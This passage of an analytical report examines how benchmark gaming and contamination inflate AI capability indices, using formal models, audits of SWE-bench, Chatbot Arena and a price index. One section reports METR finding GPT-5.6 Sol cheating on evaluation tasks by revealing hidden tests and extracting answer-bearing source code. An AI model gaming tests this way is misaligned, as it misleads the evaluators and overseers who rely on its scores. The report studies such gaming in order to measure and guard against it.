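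*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that training models on reworded benchmark questions also improved their scores on other questions from the same benchmark, for which they had seen no duplicates. With MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the gains extended to HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Contamination had therefore taught the models something, although less than the higher scores suggested.

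A narrow gain can make an index misleading, depending on what the index is for. If a formative index includes spreadsheet work because people value it, a model that improves only at spreadsheets has still made progress. In a reflective index, the same gain counts as evidence of general ability, so the index overstates that ability as much as it would if the gain weren't real.

### How much the index moves

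Let each standardised score be

$$x_j=\lambda_jF+s_j+h_j$$

where $F$ is general ability, $\lambda_j$ the loading, $s_j$ skill specific to benchmark $j$, and $h_j$ the gamed part. For an index with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1,

$$\sum_j w_jx_j=F\sum_j w_j\lambda_j+\sum_j w_js_j+\sum_j w_jh_j$$

The last term is the error due to gaming. With twelve equal weights, inflating one benchmark by one standard deviation raises the index by 1/12, or about 0.08. Inflating six of them by the same amount raises it by 0.5.

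Ordinary measurement errors can be positive or negative, so averaging makes them cancel. Gaming only raises scores, so averaging reduces the effect of isolated cases but doesn't cancel it. If developers inflate every benchmark score by the same amount $g$, the index is too high by $g$ however many benchmarks it contains.

Inflation common to all the benchmarks also looks like general ability. If $h_j=\lambda_jg$, the scores are exactly those of a model with ability $F+g$ and no inflation, so no analysis of these scores can distinguish the two. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who raises students' scores on two different tests at once by training general test-taking skills.

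Skill at a question format could distort an index of AI progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Newer models had no clear advantage when the benchmarks were scored in the usual way, by how likely a model finds each possible answer. They had a large lead when asked to pick from a list of options, as in MMLU. Memorising the questions would not explain why the lead depended on the format. An index made only of tests in this multiple-choice format would have included the whole gain.

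If all developers game benchmarks equally, the ranking of current models stays correct, but the index still exaggerates progress since earlier models. The index would then be more reliable for choosing a model than for measuring the pace of AI progress.

### Refitting the weights

Refitting the weights reduces the influence of gamed benchmarks if developers game each benchmark separately, because the gamed part of each score then acts as noise. But if the same developers game several benchmarks together, those benchmarks correlate more strongly, and principal component analysis gives them more weight.

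Suppose six benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.5. Gaming then adds variation to three of them. This variation is unrelated to ability and equals half of each benchmark's original variance.

| Gaming of three benchmarks | Weight of each gamed benchmark | Weight of each clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Separate | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Joint | 0.43 | 0.38 |

When developers game several benchmarks together, the principal component gives each gamed benchmark 15% more weight than a clean one, but the weighted sum that best measures ability would give it less than a third of a clean one's weight. An item response model can have the same problem, because benchmarks gain influence when their results agree. A supervised index can too, if developers also optimise for its target.

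Gaming several benchmarks together may raise the correlations between them only temporarily. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the correlation between two tests to fall after a teacher has trained every student's test-taking skills to the same level, because students no longer differ in those skills. Similarly, joint gaming would raise correlations while only some developers do it, but not once they all do. Correlations could therefore return to normal while gaming continues.

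### Why concentrated weights are easier to exploit

So far the gamed parts have been fixed, but developers can choose where to put their effort. Suppose each point on the index is worth $V$ to a developer, and inflating benchmark $j$ by $h_j$ costs $\frac{c}{2}h_j^2$, so that each further bit of inflation costs more than the last. The developer chooses the $h_j$ to maximise

$$V\sum_j w_jh_j-\frac{c}{2}\sum_j h_j^2$$

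Setting the derivative for each benchmark to zero gives $h_j=Vw_j/c$. The developer games each benchmark in proportion to its weight, and the total inflation of the index is

$$\sum_j w_jh_j=\frac{V}{c}\sum_j w_j^2$$

The sum of squared weights is 1/12 for twelve equal weights and 1/3 for three, so an index of three benchmarks is inflated four times as much as an index of twelve. The developer inflates each of the three benchmarks four times as much as she would each of the twelve.

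The exact multiple depends on the assumptions. If the developer has a fixed budget for gaming and spends all of it in either case, inflation is proportional to the square root of the sum, and the three-benchmark index is inflated only twice as much.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis gives its components weights between 5% and 15%, and the squares of these weights add up to 0.115. If gaining a percentage point takes the same effort on every component, the index is about as exposed to benchmark optimisation as one with nine equal weights. If one trick raised both of its terminal benchmarks, they would act as a single component with a quarter of the weight. The sum would then rise to 0.145, equivalent to about seven equal weights.

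Sparse partial least squares is designed to concentrate weight on a few indicators. An analyst has to rescale the weights to add up to 1 before comparing it with other methods. In the earlier example with four indicators, the sum of squared weights is then 0.25 for equal weights, 0.34 for ordinary partial least squares and 0.52 for the sparse version that keeps two indicators. By this measure, thresholding increases the inflation by about half.

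Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, apply the same kind of cost model to people who change their behaviour to influence an algorithm's decision. In one of their simulations, the behaviour that best predicts the outcome is easy to fake, and another that predicts it slightly less well is hard to fake. Lasso, a sparse method that sets weak coefficients to zero, drops the hard-to-fake behaviour first, because its selection depends only on how well each behaviour predicted the outcome before anyone had a reason to fake it.

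### When a few benchmarks are safer

Keeping only a few benchmarks can reduce inflation if those few are hard to game. Let $c_j$ measure how hard benchmark $j$ is to game, so that inflation becomes $V\sum_j w_j^2/c_j$. Suppose three benchmarks have private tasks and careful scoring, and are ten times as hard to game as the other nine.

| Weights | Inflation, for $V=1$ and a cost of 1 on the nine cheap benchmarks |
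|---|---|
| Three cheap benchmarks only | 0.333 |
| All twelve, equally weighted | 0.065 |
| Three costly benchmarks only | 0.033 |
| All twelve, weighted in proportion to cost | 0.026 |

An index of only the three benchmarks that are harder to game is inflated half as much as an equally weighted index of all twelve. The three-benchmark index is the better choice when its benchmarks take more than five times as much effort to game as the others.

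If the discarded benchmarks have low loadings, meaning they barely reflect ability, dropping them makes the index respond more strongly to real progress, which can offset the effect of concentrating weight on fewer benchmarks. Suppose all twelve benchmarks are equally hard to game, and three have loadings of 0.9 and nine have 0.3. Gaming then inflates an index of those three as much as an equally weighted index of all twelve, relative to how strongly each index responds to ability.

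When benchmarks differ in both the effort needed to game them ($c_j$) and the strength of their link with ability ($\lambda_j$), the weights that minimise inflation for a given response to ability are proportional to $c_j\lambda_j$. A benchmark gets zero weight only if gaming it takes no effort or it has no link with ability. Being easy to game is therefore a reason to give a benchmark a small weight, but not to remove it. Noise or the expense of running it may still justify removal.

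It is hard to know how difficult each benchmark is to game. Björkegren and colleagues measured the difficulty of manipulating phone-use data in an experiment in Kenya, where they paid 1,557 people to change one aspect of their phone use at a time. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to manipulate than measures of variation. Index makers could do something similar by training copies of an open-weight model for one benchmark at a time and recording how much compute each gain required. They would have to repeat the exercise as developers discovered new methods.

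### Effort on what the index leaves out

Gaming may also draw effort away from unmeasured tasks, a loss that never appears in the index. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled this with a worker who divides her effort between several tasks. At her best choice, the marginal cost of effort on each task equals the reward for it. The rule $h_j=Vw_j/c$ is a special case in which the cost of effort on one task doesn't depend on effort on the others.

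The results change if the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided among tasks. Each hour then goes to the best-rewarded task, so an unrewarded task gets no time if any other task is rewarded. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a teacher paid by test results may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills on the test. They prove that if an unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no performance bonus, provided the worker is willing to do some work without one.

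The makers of an AI index can't adopt that solution, because customers and investors, not the index makers, reward developers. Customers also notice qualities that no benchmark covers, so developers get some reward for work on unmeasured tasks. The model applies best when buyers and investors rely on the published number because they can't judge the systems themselves.

In the model, rewarding measured tasks can also help unmeasured ones, if work on one task makes the other easier. If training for benchmarks builds a general ability, an index encourages useful work well beyond the tasks it includes, but if training builds separate skills, the index draws effort away from everything else. The dispute over the general factor therefore bears on how an index affects AI development, as well as on what it measures.

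How much of an index's rise is real depends on the relative costs of raising ability and gaming benchmarks. Suppose a developer can also raise ability, at a quadratic cost, and every benchmark has a loading of 1. If ability costs as much to raise as a single benchmark costs to game, 8% of the index's rise is false with twelve equally weighted benchmarks and 25% with three. If ability costs ten times as much, the shares are 45% and 77%. An index could therefore become less reliable without any change in its construction if real progress became more expensive.

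### Goodhart's law in four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four variants, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selecting on a noisy measure, as when a developer reports the best of many runs. The top score usually reflects luck as well as ability. Averaging across benchmarks is an effective defence. If benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and a model scores two standard deviations above average on one of them, its expected score on another is 1.58 standard deviations above average. If its mean score across twelve benchmarks is two standard deviations above average, about 98% of that lead should reflect what the benchmarks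 have in common.

*Extremal* Goodhart means that a relationship found among ordinary cases breaks down among extreme ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is weak, and higher scores still indicate better results. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the correlation turns negative among the top scores, so choosing the highest scorer does harm. An exploited grader can produce such errors. In an unweighted average of twelve percentage scores, one benchmark can't move the index by more than 8.3 points, but there is no such limit when the index uses logits or uncapped Elo ratings.

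*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may learn to reward length. A model trained against that grader will then write longer answers that are no better.

In the *adversarial* form, someone whose aims differ from those of the index's makers responds to the choice of measure, as when a developer distributes effort according to the published weights. Averaging more benchmarks reduces this response, but only if they can't all be gamed by the same method.

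### Protecting individual benchmarks

Keeping questions private is the usual remedy for contamination. It prevents copies from spreading on the web, but doesn't stop developers from training on similar tasks. Private questions can also leak during testing, because an evaluator has to send them to the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that a developer who serves its own model can collect every prompt that Chatbot Arena sends to it. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes, and FrontierMath, which is mostly private, has had many errors.

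Developers can search their own training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs. It checks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The check for meaning is necessary because exact matching misses paraphrases. Outsiders can rarely repeat such a search, since most developers don't release their training data.

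Replacing tasks regularly makes copies of the old ones less useful, whether they came from the web or from earlier tests. But new tasks are expensive to write, and each replacement creates the linking problem described in the previous section. If the new tasks keep the same format, training on look-alike tasks will still raise scores.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend countering look-alike training by giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, which required little compute compared with the original training. But evaluators need to be able to train the models, and many leading developers don't publish theirs. The adjusted score also measures how well a model can do after equal preparation, whereas a buyer may want to know how well it does as sold.

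Selective reporting is simpler to fix, because the index maker can require all scores to come from one released version of a model and count every run. Doing so means either paying for independent tests or trusting developers to disclose their failures. To guard against flawed scorers, evaluators can read samples of high-scoring work and have a second scorer grade it, but this takes skilled labour and becomes harder as tasks get longer.

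### Checking for scores that are too high

An analyst can predict each of a model's benchmark scores from its other results and investigate scores far above the prediction. If every pair of twelve benchmarks correlates at 0.79, the standard deviation of the prediction errors is about 0.48 times that of the scores. A threshold of two standard deviations of the prediction error therefore flags scores that are above the prediction by at least about one standard deviation of the scores.

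This threshold would miss about half of the cases in which gaming added one standard deviation to a score, and about five in six of those in which it added half a standard deviation. Among 100 honest models with twelve scores each, it would still flag about 27 scores by chance. Raising the threshold to three errors cuts the false alarms to one or two but misses more gaming. The check also flags models that are genuine specialists, so a flagged score should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty.

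The check misses almost all inflation that is shared across benchmarks, because shared inflation raises the predicted score along with the actual one. Detecting it requires tests that developers haven't had the chance to optimise for.

### Medians and trimmed means

Robust averages limit the influence of a few badly inflated scores. The *breakdown point* of an average is the smallest share of its inputs that can push the result to any value. With twelve scores, it is one in twelve for the mean, three in twelve for a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest, and six in twelve for the median.

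The next table shows how far each average moves when developers inflate some of the twelve benchmarks by three standard deviations each. It assumes equal loadings and correlations of 0.79.

| Benchmarks inflated | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Using the median benchmark score protects an index well when only one or two scorers are exploited. Once half of the benchmarks are inflated, the median is no better than the mean, and it offers no protection against inflation shared by all the benchmarks.

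The median has other drawbacks. With twelve benchmarks, specific skills and luck add about 40% more variance to the median than to the mean. The median also doesn't reflect how well a model does on its best benchmarks, even if those results are genuine. If seven of the twelve saturate and models keep improving on the other five, the median can stop rising.

A developer who knows a model's scores can also target the median. Small changes affect the median only through the two middle scores, each with a weight of one half, so the easiest way to raise the index is to raise those two. With the correlations above, this works for about a tenth of a standard deviation before neighbouring benchmarks become the middle ones. A trimmed mean spreads the weight over eight scores and is a reasonable compromise for an analyst who is worried about isolated faults but wants to keep most of the information.

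### Fixed weights and hidden components

Fixing the weights in advance prevents joint gaming from raising the weights of the affected benchmarks, and stops index makers from choosing weights that favour a particular model. But it also lets developers know exactly what to aim for. Law schools had the same knowledge of the *U.S. News* rankings, which gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' employment and 15% to resources. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that schools cut their number of full-time students to raise the median admission score, and created jobs for their own graduates.

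Refitting after each round of gaming is an unreliable alternative. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how standard methods can fail, a published rule's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people responded to it. Refitting reduced the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, but the rule took about a thousand rounds to get close to stable. When each refit used only the latest round, the weights swung between high and low values. A rule that anticipated manipulation had an error of 1.9 from the start, although it did worse than the ordinary rule when nobody manipulated anything. In the Kenyan experiment, publishing the rule reduced the performance of standard methods by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the method that allowed for manipulation.

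Björkegren and colleagues also found that manipulation can improve predictions if the people best at it are the ones a rule is meant to identify. By analogy, if the most capable AI developers are also the best at optimising for benchmarks, gaming could make an index's ranking more accurate while exaggerating the pace of progress.

Index makers can also keep some components secret until after models are released. Suppose developers know that an index will use three of twelve candidate benchmarks, chosen at random after release. Each benchmark then has an expected weight of 1/12, so developers game each one only as much as they would if the index used all twelve. Expected inflation is a quarter of what it would be if developers knew the three in advance. But the index still uses only three benchmarks, so it measures ability less precisely than one that uses all twelve.

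Ederer and colleagues found that hidden weights help only under certain conditions. In their model, a worker knows which of two tasks is easier for her and tends to concentrate on it. Uncertainty about the weights encourages her to balance her efforts if she dislikes risk enough, but the employer also has to pay her for bearing that risk. Published weights are better if she doesn't dislike risk enough, if she has no private knowledge to exploit, or if the employer doesn't need balanced effort.

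Loss of trust may be the larger drawback of protecting a public index from gaming. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) lists secrecy, randomisation and choosing measures after the fact as ways to reduce gaming, but warns that they can seem unfair and make it harder for participants to trust the result. A developer with a low score can't check a hidden component, and may suspect that the index maker chose it to suit a competitor. Index makers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden tasks and weights beforehand, then release the tasks when they retire them. Outsiders could then verify that nobody had changed the rules, but only after the index had influenced decisions.

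## Measured effects of gaming on benchmarks and indices

Researchers have measured the effects of gaming on single benchmarks much more often than on indices. SWE-bench, a family of tests in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source software, is one of the best-documented cases.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before programmers fixed it, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original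 fix, such as a function's name, that weren't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, and comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Some of the other problems may also have faults. Faults of this kind are not gaming, and on their own they make scores too low. If no honest repair could pass any of the 82, the highest score possible without gaming would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the faults could explain much of the recent slowdown.

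Tests that require details the problem description doesn't clearly specify make memory more valuable, because a model that remembers the original repair already knows those details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that programmers had added this parameter in about version 4.1 of the software. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. That doesn't prove the rise was false, since earlier models may have remembered the same repairs.

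OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some original repairs or descriptions, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID number. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the material in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

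OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation after a second audit in July 2026. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

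Some broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro lower scores because their tests reject correct repairs, while others raise scores because their tests check too little and pass incomplete repairs. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes, worth 14 percentage points, must have come from broken ones. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in only about 69 tasks, so models probably also passed some tasks by guessing or remembering details that the tests required but the tasks didn't state.

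By the same counts, broken tasks explain at most 34 points of the rise, and probably less. Even if the first model passed none of the 249 broken tasks and the latest passed all of them, passes on sound tasks rose by at least 168, or 23 points. Neither the 34-point nor the 23-point figure measures gaming, because some passes on broken tasks were deserved and a model may have remembered the answers to sound ones.

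### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating during the test can matter even more than faulty tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

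| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

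METR's standard rule measures what the model achieved by permitted means. It underestimates ability if Sol could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating, and overestimates it if METR missed some of the cheating. Discarding the cheating runs removes all the data on several long tasks, which is why the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, citing the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

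An index that used the time horizon would have this uncertainty too, and its users could not tell which rule produced the number. Cheating that depends on a particular test environment also differs from contamination, because new tasks in the same environment would not stop it.

### Public and private questions

To estimate how much exposure to the questions has raised a model's score, researchers can test it on questions that nobody has published. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the inflation gap for model $m$ as

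$$\text{gap}(m)=\text{score}(m,\text{public})-\text{score}(m,\text{matched private})$$

The private tasks have to be as hard as the public ones. Repeating the procedure that produced the public set doesn't guarantee this, so a lower private score may mean only that the private tasks are harder.

Two studies from 2024 found that some models scored much higher on public benchmarks than on private versions of them. The first rebuilt GSM8K as a private test called GSM1k, on which several model families did up to 13% worse, according to *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper introducing a test of Thai legal questions. The second tested 20 models on a public question-answering benchmark and a private twin written for the study. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that some public scores were up to 16 percentage points higher, although the two sets had passed four checks of statistical similarity.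 These are the largest gaps, not typical ones, and neither study tested the long software tasks that now have a large weight in indices.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models scored higher on the public tasks, and the gap (public minus private) ranged from −0.8 to 9.6 points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models.

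The average gap is weak evidence of gaming. If models solve about half of the tasks, a random split of 1,000 tasks into two halves would give the gap a standard error of about 3 points. Every model takes the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be easier, it would favour all of them. The differences between developers are more informative because they don't depend on the average difficulty of each half. But each group had few models, and the easier half may have suited some models more than others. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination.

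When a benchmark is split into public and private questions, subtracting the average gap between the two scores from each model's own gap removes the difference in difficulty, but also any gaming that all the models share. A split benchmark can therefore show which developers gain more than others from public questions, but not how much all of them gain.

*GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, used item response models to estimate ability separately from public and private questions. Across 47 model configurations, the two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no configuration did conspicuously better on the public questions. This is good evidence against large differences in exposure between models, but weaker evidence against exposure they share. Researchers usually estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' answers, so questions that every model has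 seen will simply look easier.

Comparing a model's scores on the hidden and released parts of a benchmark can help detect gaming only if the normal gap between them is known. *NitiBench+* tested 13 models on a hidden part and on a part intended for release, and the two scores differed by 0.05 points on average and by 0.16 at most. The paper proposes treating a much larger gap in a future model as proof that the model has seen the released part. Such a gap would not be proof, since training on similar questions could also produce one, but the baseline shows which gaps are too large to be chance.

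Private questions also have costs and limits:

- **Noise.** In a simulation of 13 benchmarks, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) assumes that measurement noise grows as $1/\sqrt{h}$ when a fraction $h$ of the questions is private. A score based on a private tenth would be about 3.2 times as noisy as one based on every question.
- **Coverage.** *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private test set addresses only one. Some contamination happens during a test run, so nobody can rule it out when publishing the benchmark. The classification itself is still unsettled, because two outside coders who applied it to the same documents agreed only weakly.

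### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, selecting the best of several variants can raise a developer's score even if nobody has seen the questions in advance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used data on two million votes and 243 models to study how developers prepare for the leaderboard. On the main leaderboard, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

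The researchers also ran their own test with two variants of Aya-Vision-32B, a model from Cohere, that had looked about equally good in internal evaluations. The variants scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. A 38-point lead means that voters would prefer the higher-scoring variant about 55% of the time. Part of the gap may be luck, since the margins of error are 18 to 29 points. The simulations are less useful because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

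A training experiment gives clearer evidence that training on Arena data mainly improves results on Arena-like tests. When the share of Arena data in a fixed amount of training data was raised from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. Developers have unequal access to this data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, whereas 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

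The Arena's operators rejected much of the criticism. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. The Decoder reports that the operators also alleged factual errors, denied that testing several variants automatically gives an advantage, and said that only the released model enters the rankings.

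Ranking only the released model, using only votes cast after its release, would remove lucky scores. But a variant chosen because it suits Arena voters would keep its advantage in the new votes. That advantage, like other narrow gains, misleads only readers who take the score as a measure of general ability. The researchers disclosed that several of them had submitted Cohere's models to the Arena, so they had an interest too.

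None of this enters the two main capability indices directly, because neither includes Arena ratings.

### Removing suspect benchmarks from a price index

The most detailed test of an index is in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which examined how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling, based on developers' list prices per unit of text. Tracking each model's own price would miss most of the decline, because a given level of capability gets less expensive mainly when a better model is released at a similar price. Zhu therefore estimated capability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using an item response model similar to the one behind the ECI. Ten benchmarks, called anchors, connected older and newer models.

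For each month, Zhu estimated how much more a more capable model costs. This price gradient, $\beta$, is the rise in the logarithm of price for each standard deviation of capability. The change in the quality-adjusted price is then

$$\Delta\,\overline{\log p}-\beta\,\Delta\bar\theta$$

where the first term is the change in the average log price and $\Delta\bar\theta$ is the change in the average capability of the models on sale.

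To look for contamination, Zhu first planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, since only the later ones could have trained on it. This was impossible for seven of the ten anchor benchmarks, which were older than nearly all the models. A second test grouped models by release year and checked whether equally capable models from different years scored differently on a benchmark, after allowing for scores that flatten near the ceiling. This test was possible for nine anchors and flagged six: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC (school science questions), GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

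A flag does not prove contamination, because models from different years differ in more than their exposure to the test questions. Five of the six flagged benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and none of the three that passed are. Training in the multiple-choice format, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer models, could therefore produce a similar pattern. The benchmarks that Zhu kept may also be contaminated, since the first test flagged all three of those it could be run on (WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR's time horizons).

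Zhu then refitted the capability scale without the six. The 496 models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the price index changed by 0.49 log points a year, according to Zhu's earlier paper on economic benchmarks. The November 2026 version of the price study gives three figures for the change, depending on how it handles uncertainty in the capability estimates.

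| Treatment of capability estimates | Yearly fall in log price, all anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

In the last row, removing the six benchmarks reduces the estimated fall in price from 59% to 32% a year. In the first row, which uses the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the interval includes zero, so the data don't establish a change. That method tends to make the price gradient too small, and Zhu doesn't know which of the three methods is right.

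Dropping six of ten anchors would probably change the index somewhat even if none were contaminated, because fewer tests would connect old and new models. There are 210 ways to keep four of the ten anchors. Refitting the scale with each set of four would show whether removing the flagged six has an unusual effect.

### Stable ranks and unstable distances

The price index changed because the gradient roughly halved. With all anchors and estimates treated as exact, the average capability of models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations in 18 months, or 0.99 a year. Multiplied by the median gradient of 1.00, this contributes about 0.99 a year to the fall in price. Without the six, capability rose by 1.55 standard deviations, but the gradient was only 0.48, so the contribution was about 0.50. Zhu's month-by-month figures for the two contributions are 0.96 and 0.46. The rest of the calculation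 is the rise in average list prices, which was 0.07 a year in both cases.

A regression gradient can halve without any model changing rank. If three models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 and log prices of 0, 1 and 2, regressing log price on capability gives a gradient of 1. If a new fit raises the best model's capability from 2 to 4, the order stays the same, but the gradient falls to 0.46. Rank correlations can't detect this change because they depend only on order.

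In this case, the rate at which prices fell is the unstable figure. Zhu's measure of capability progress barely changed, rising slightly. If contamination had mainly inflated the scores of newer models, removing the contaminated benchmarks should have reduced the measured progress. This evidence is limited because Zhu measures progress in standard deviations. If gaming had stretched the whole scale evenly, dividing by the standard deviation would have hidden it.

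Even when correlations are high, the measured rate of progress can be far off. Suppose true ability rises by 0.5 units a year, models released at the same time differ with a standard deviation of 0.3, and gaming inflates new models' scores by an additional 0.2 units each year. For models released evenly over four years, the inflated index correlates with true ability at 0.99 but exaggerates the rate of progress by 40%. An index maker who checks for gaming by removing suspect benchmarks should therefore publish the recalculated rate of progress as well as the correlation.

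### Evidence on the main indices

The checks described so far on the two main capability indices were not designed to detect gaming. Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random, which can lower the estimated rate of progress by about a fifth but doesn't single out the benchmarks most likely to be gamed. Zhu predicted each of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks from the others, but this test doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate because of ability or shared gaming.

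Agreement between indices is also weak evidence against gaming, because these measures draw on many of the same benchmarks and would probably agree even if gaming had inflated them all. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.97 between Artificial Analysis's index and other measures, including the ECI. The correlation was lowest with Chatbot Arena ratings, while GPQA Diamond, which Zhu's audit flagged, tied for the highest. Zhu's own capability scale had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models.

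Zhu's test for suspicious benchmarks can also miss gaming common to every developer, because such gaming raises the capability estimates along with the scores. Comparing current models with old ones could help detect it. A model that developers finished training before a benchmark existed can't have been trained on its questions, so any gap between its public and private scores must come from chance or a difference in difficulty. For example, old models might score 40% on the public questions and 37% on new private ones, while current models score 80% and 70%. Difficulty would then explain about three points of the current models' ten-point gap, and the other seven or so would need another explanation, even if every developer's models showed the same gap. Researchers could run this test on open-weight models, whose old versions remain available. It would miss training on similar tasks that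 raises public and private scores alike, and it only works on benchmarks where the old models score well above zero, which rules out many of the hard tests that now carry the most weight.

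## Forecasting from an index and checking it against the world

If gaming grows each year, an index rises faster than ability does, and a forecast that extends the index's trend will overstate future gains in ability. Forecasters need to know how analysts estimated the trend and whether evidence from outside the benchmarks supports it.

### The trend since GPT-4

Analysts usually keep only the models that scored higher than every earlier release, plot their scores against release date, and fit a straight line. To look for a break in the trend, they fit two lines that meet at some date, choose the date that gives the smallest errors, and compare the slopes.

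The table lists some of the record holders on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The values come from different editions of the index.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

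The record score rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Epoch AI puts growth at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A least-squares line through the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 rises by 14.2 points a year. Extending the line gives a score of 165 for September 2026, when Astra scored 167, and 168 for early November, when Fable 5.2 scored 174.

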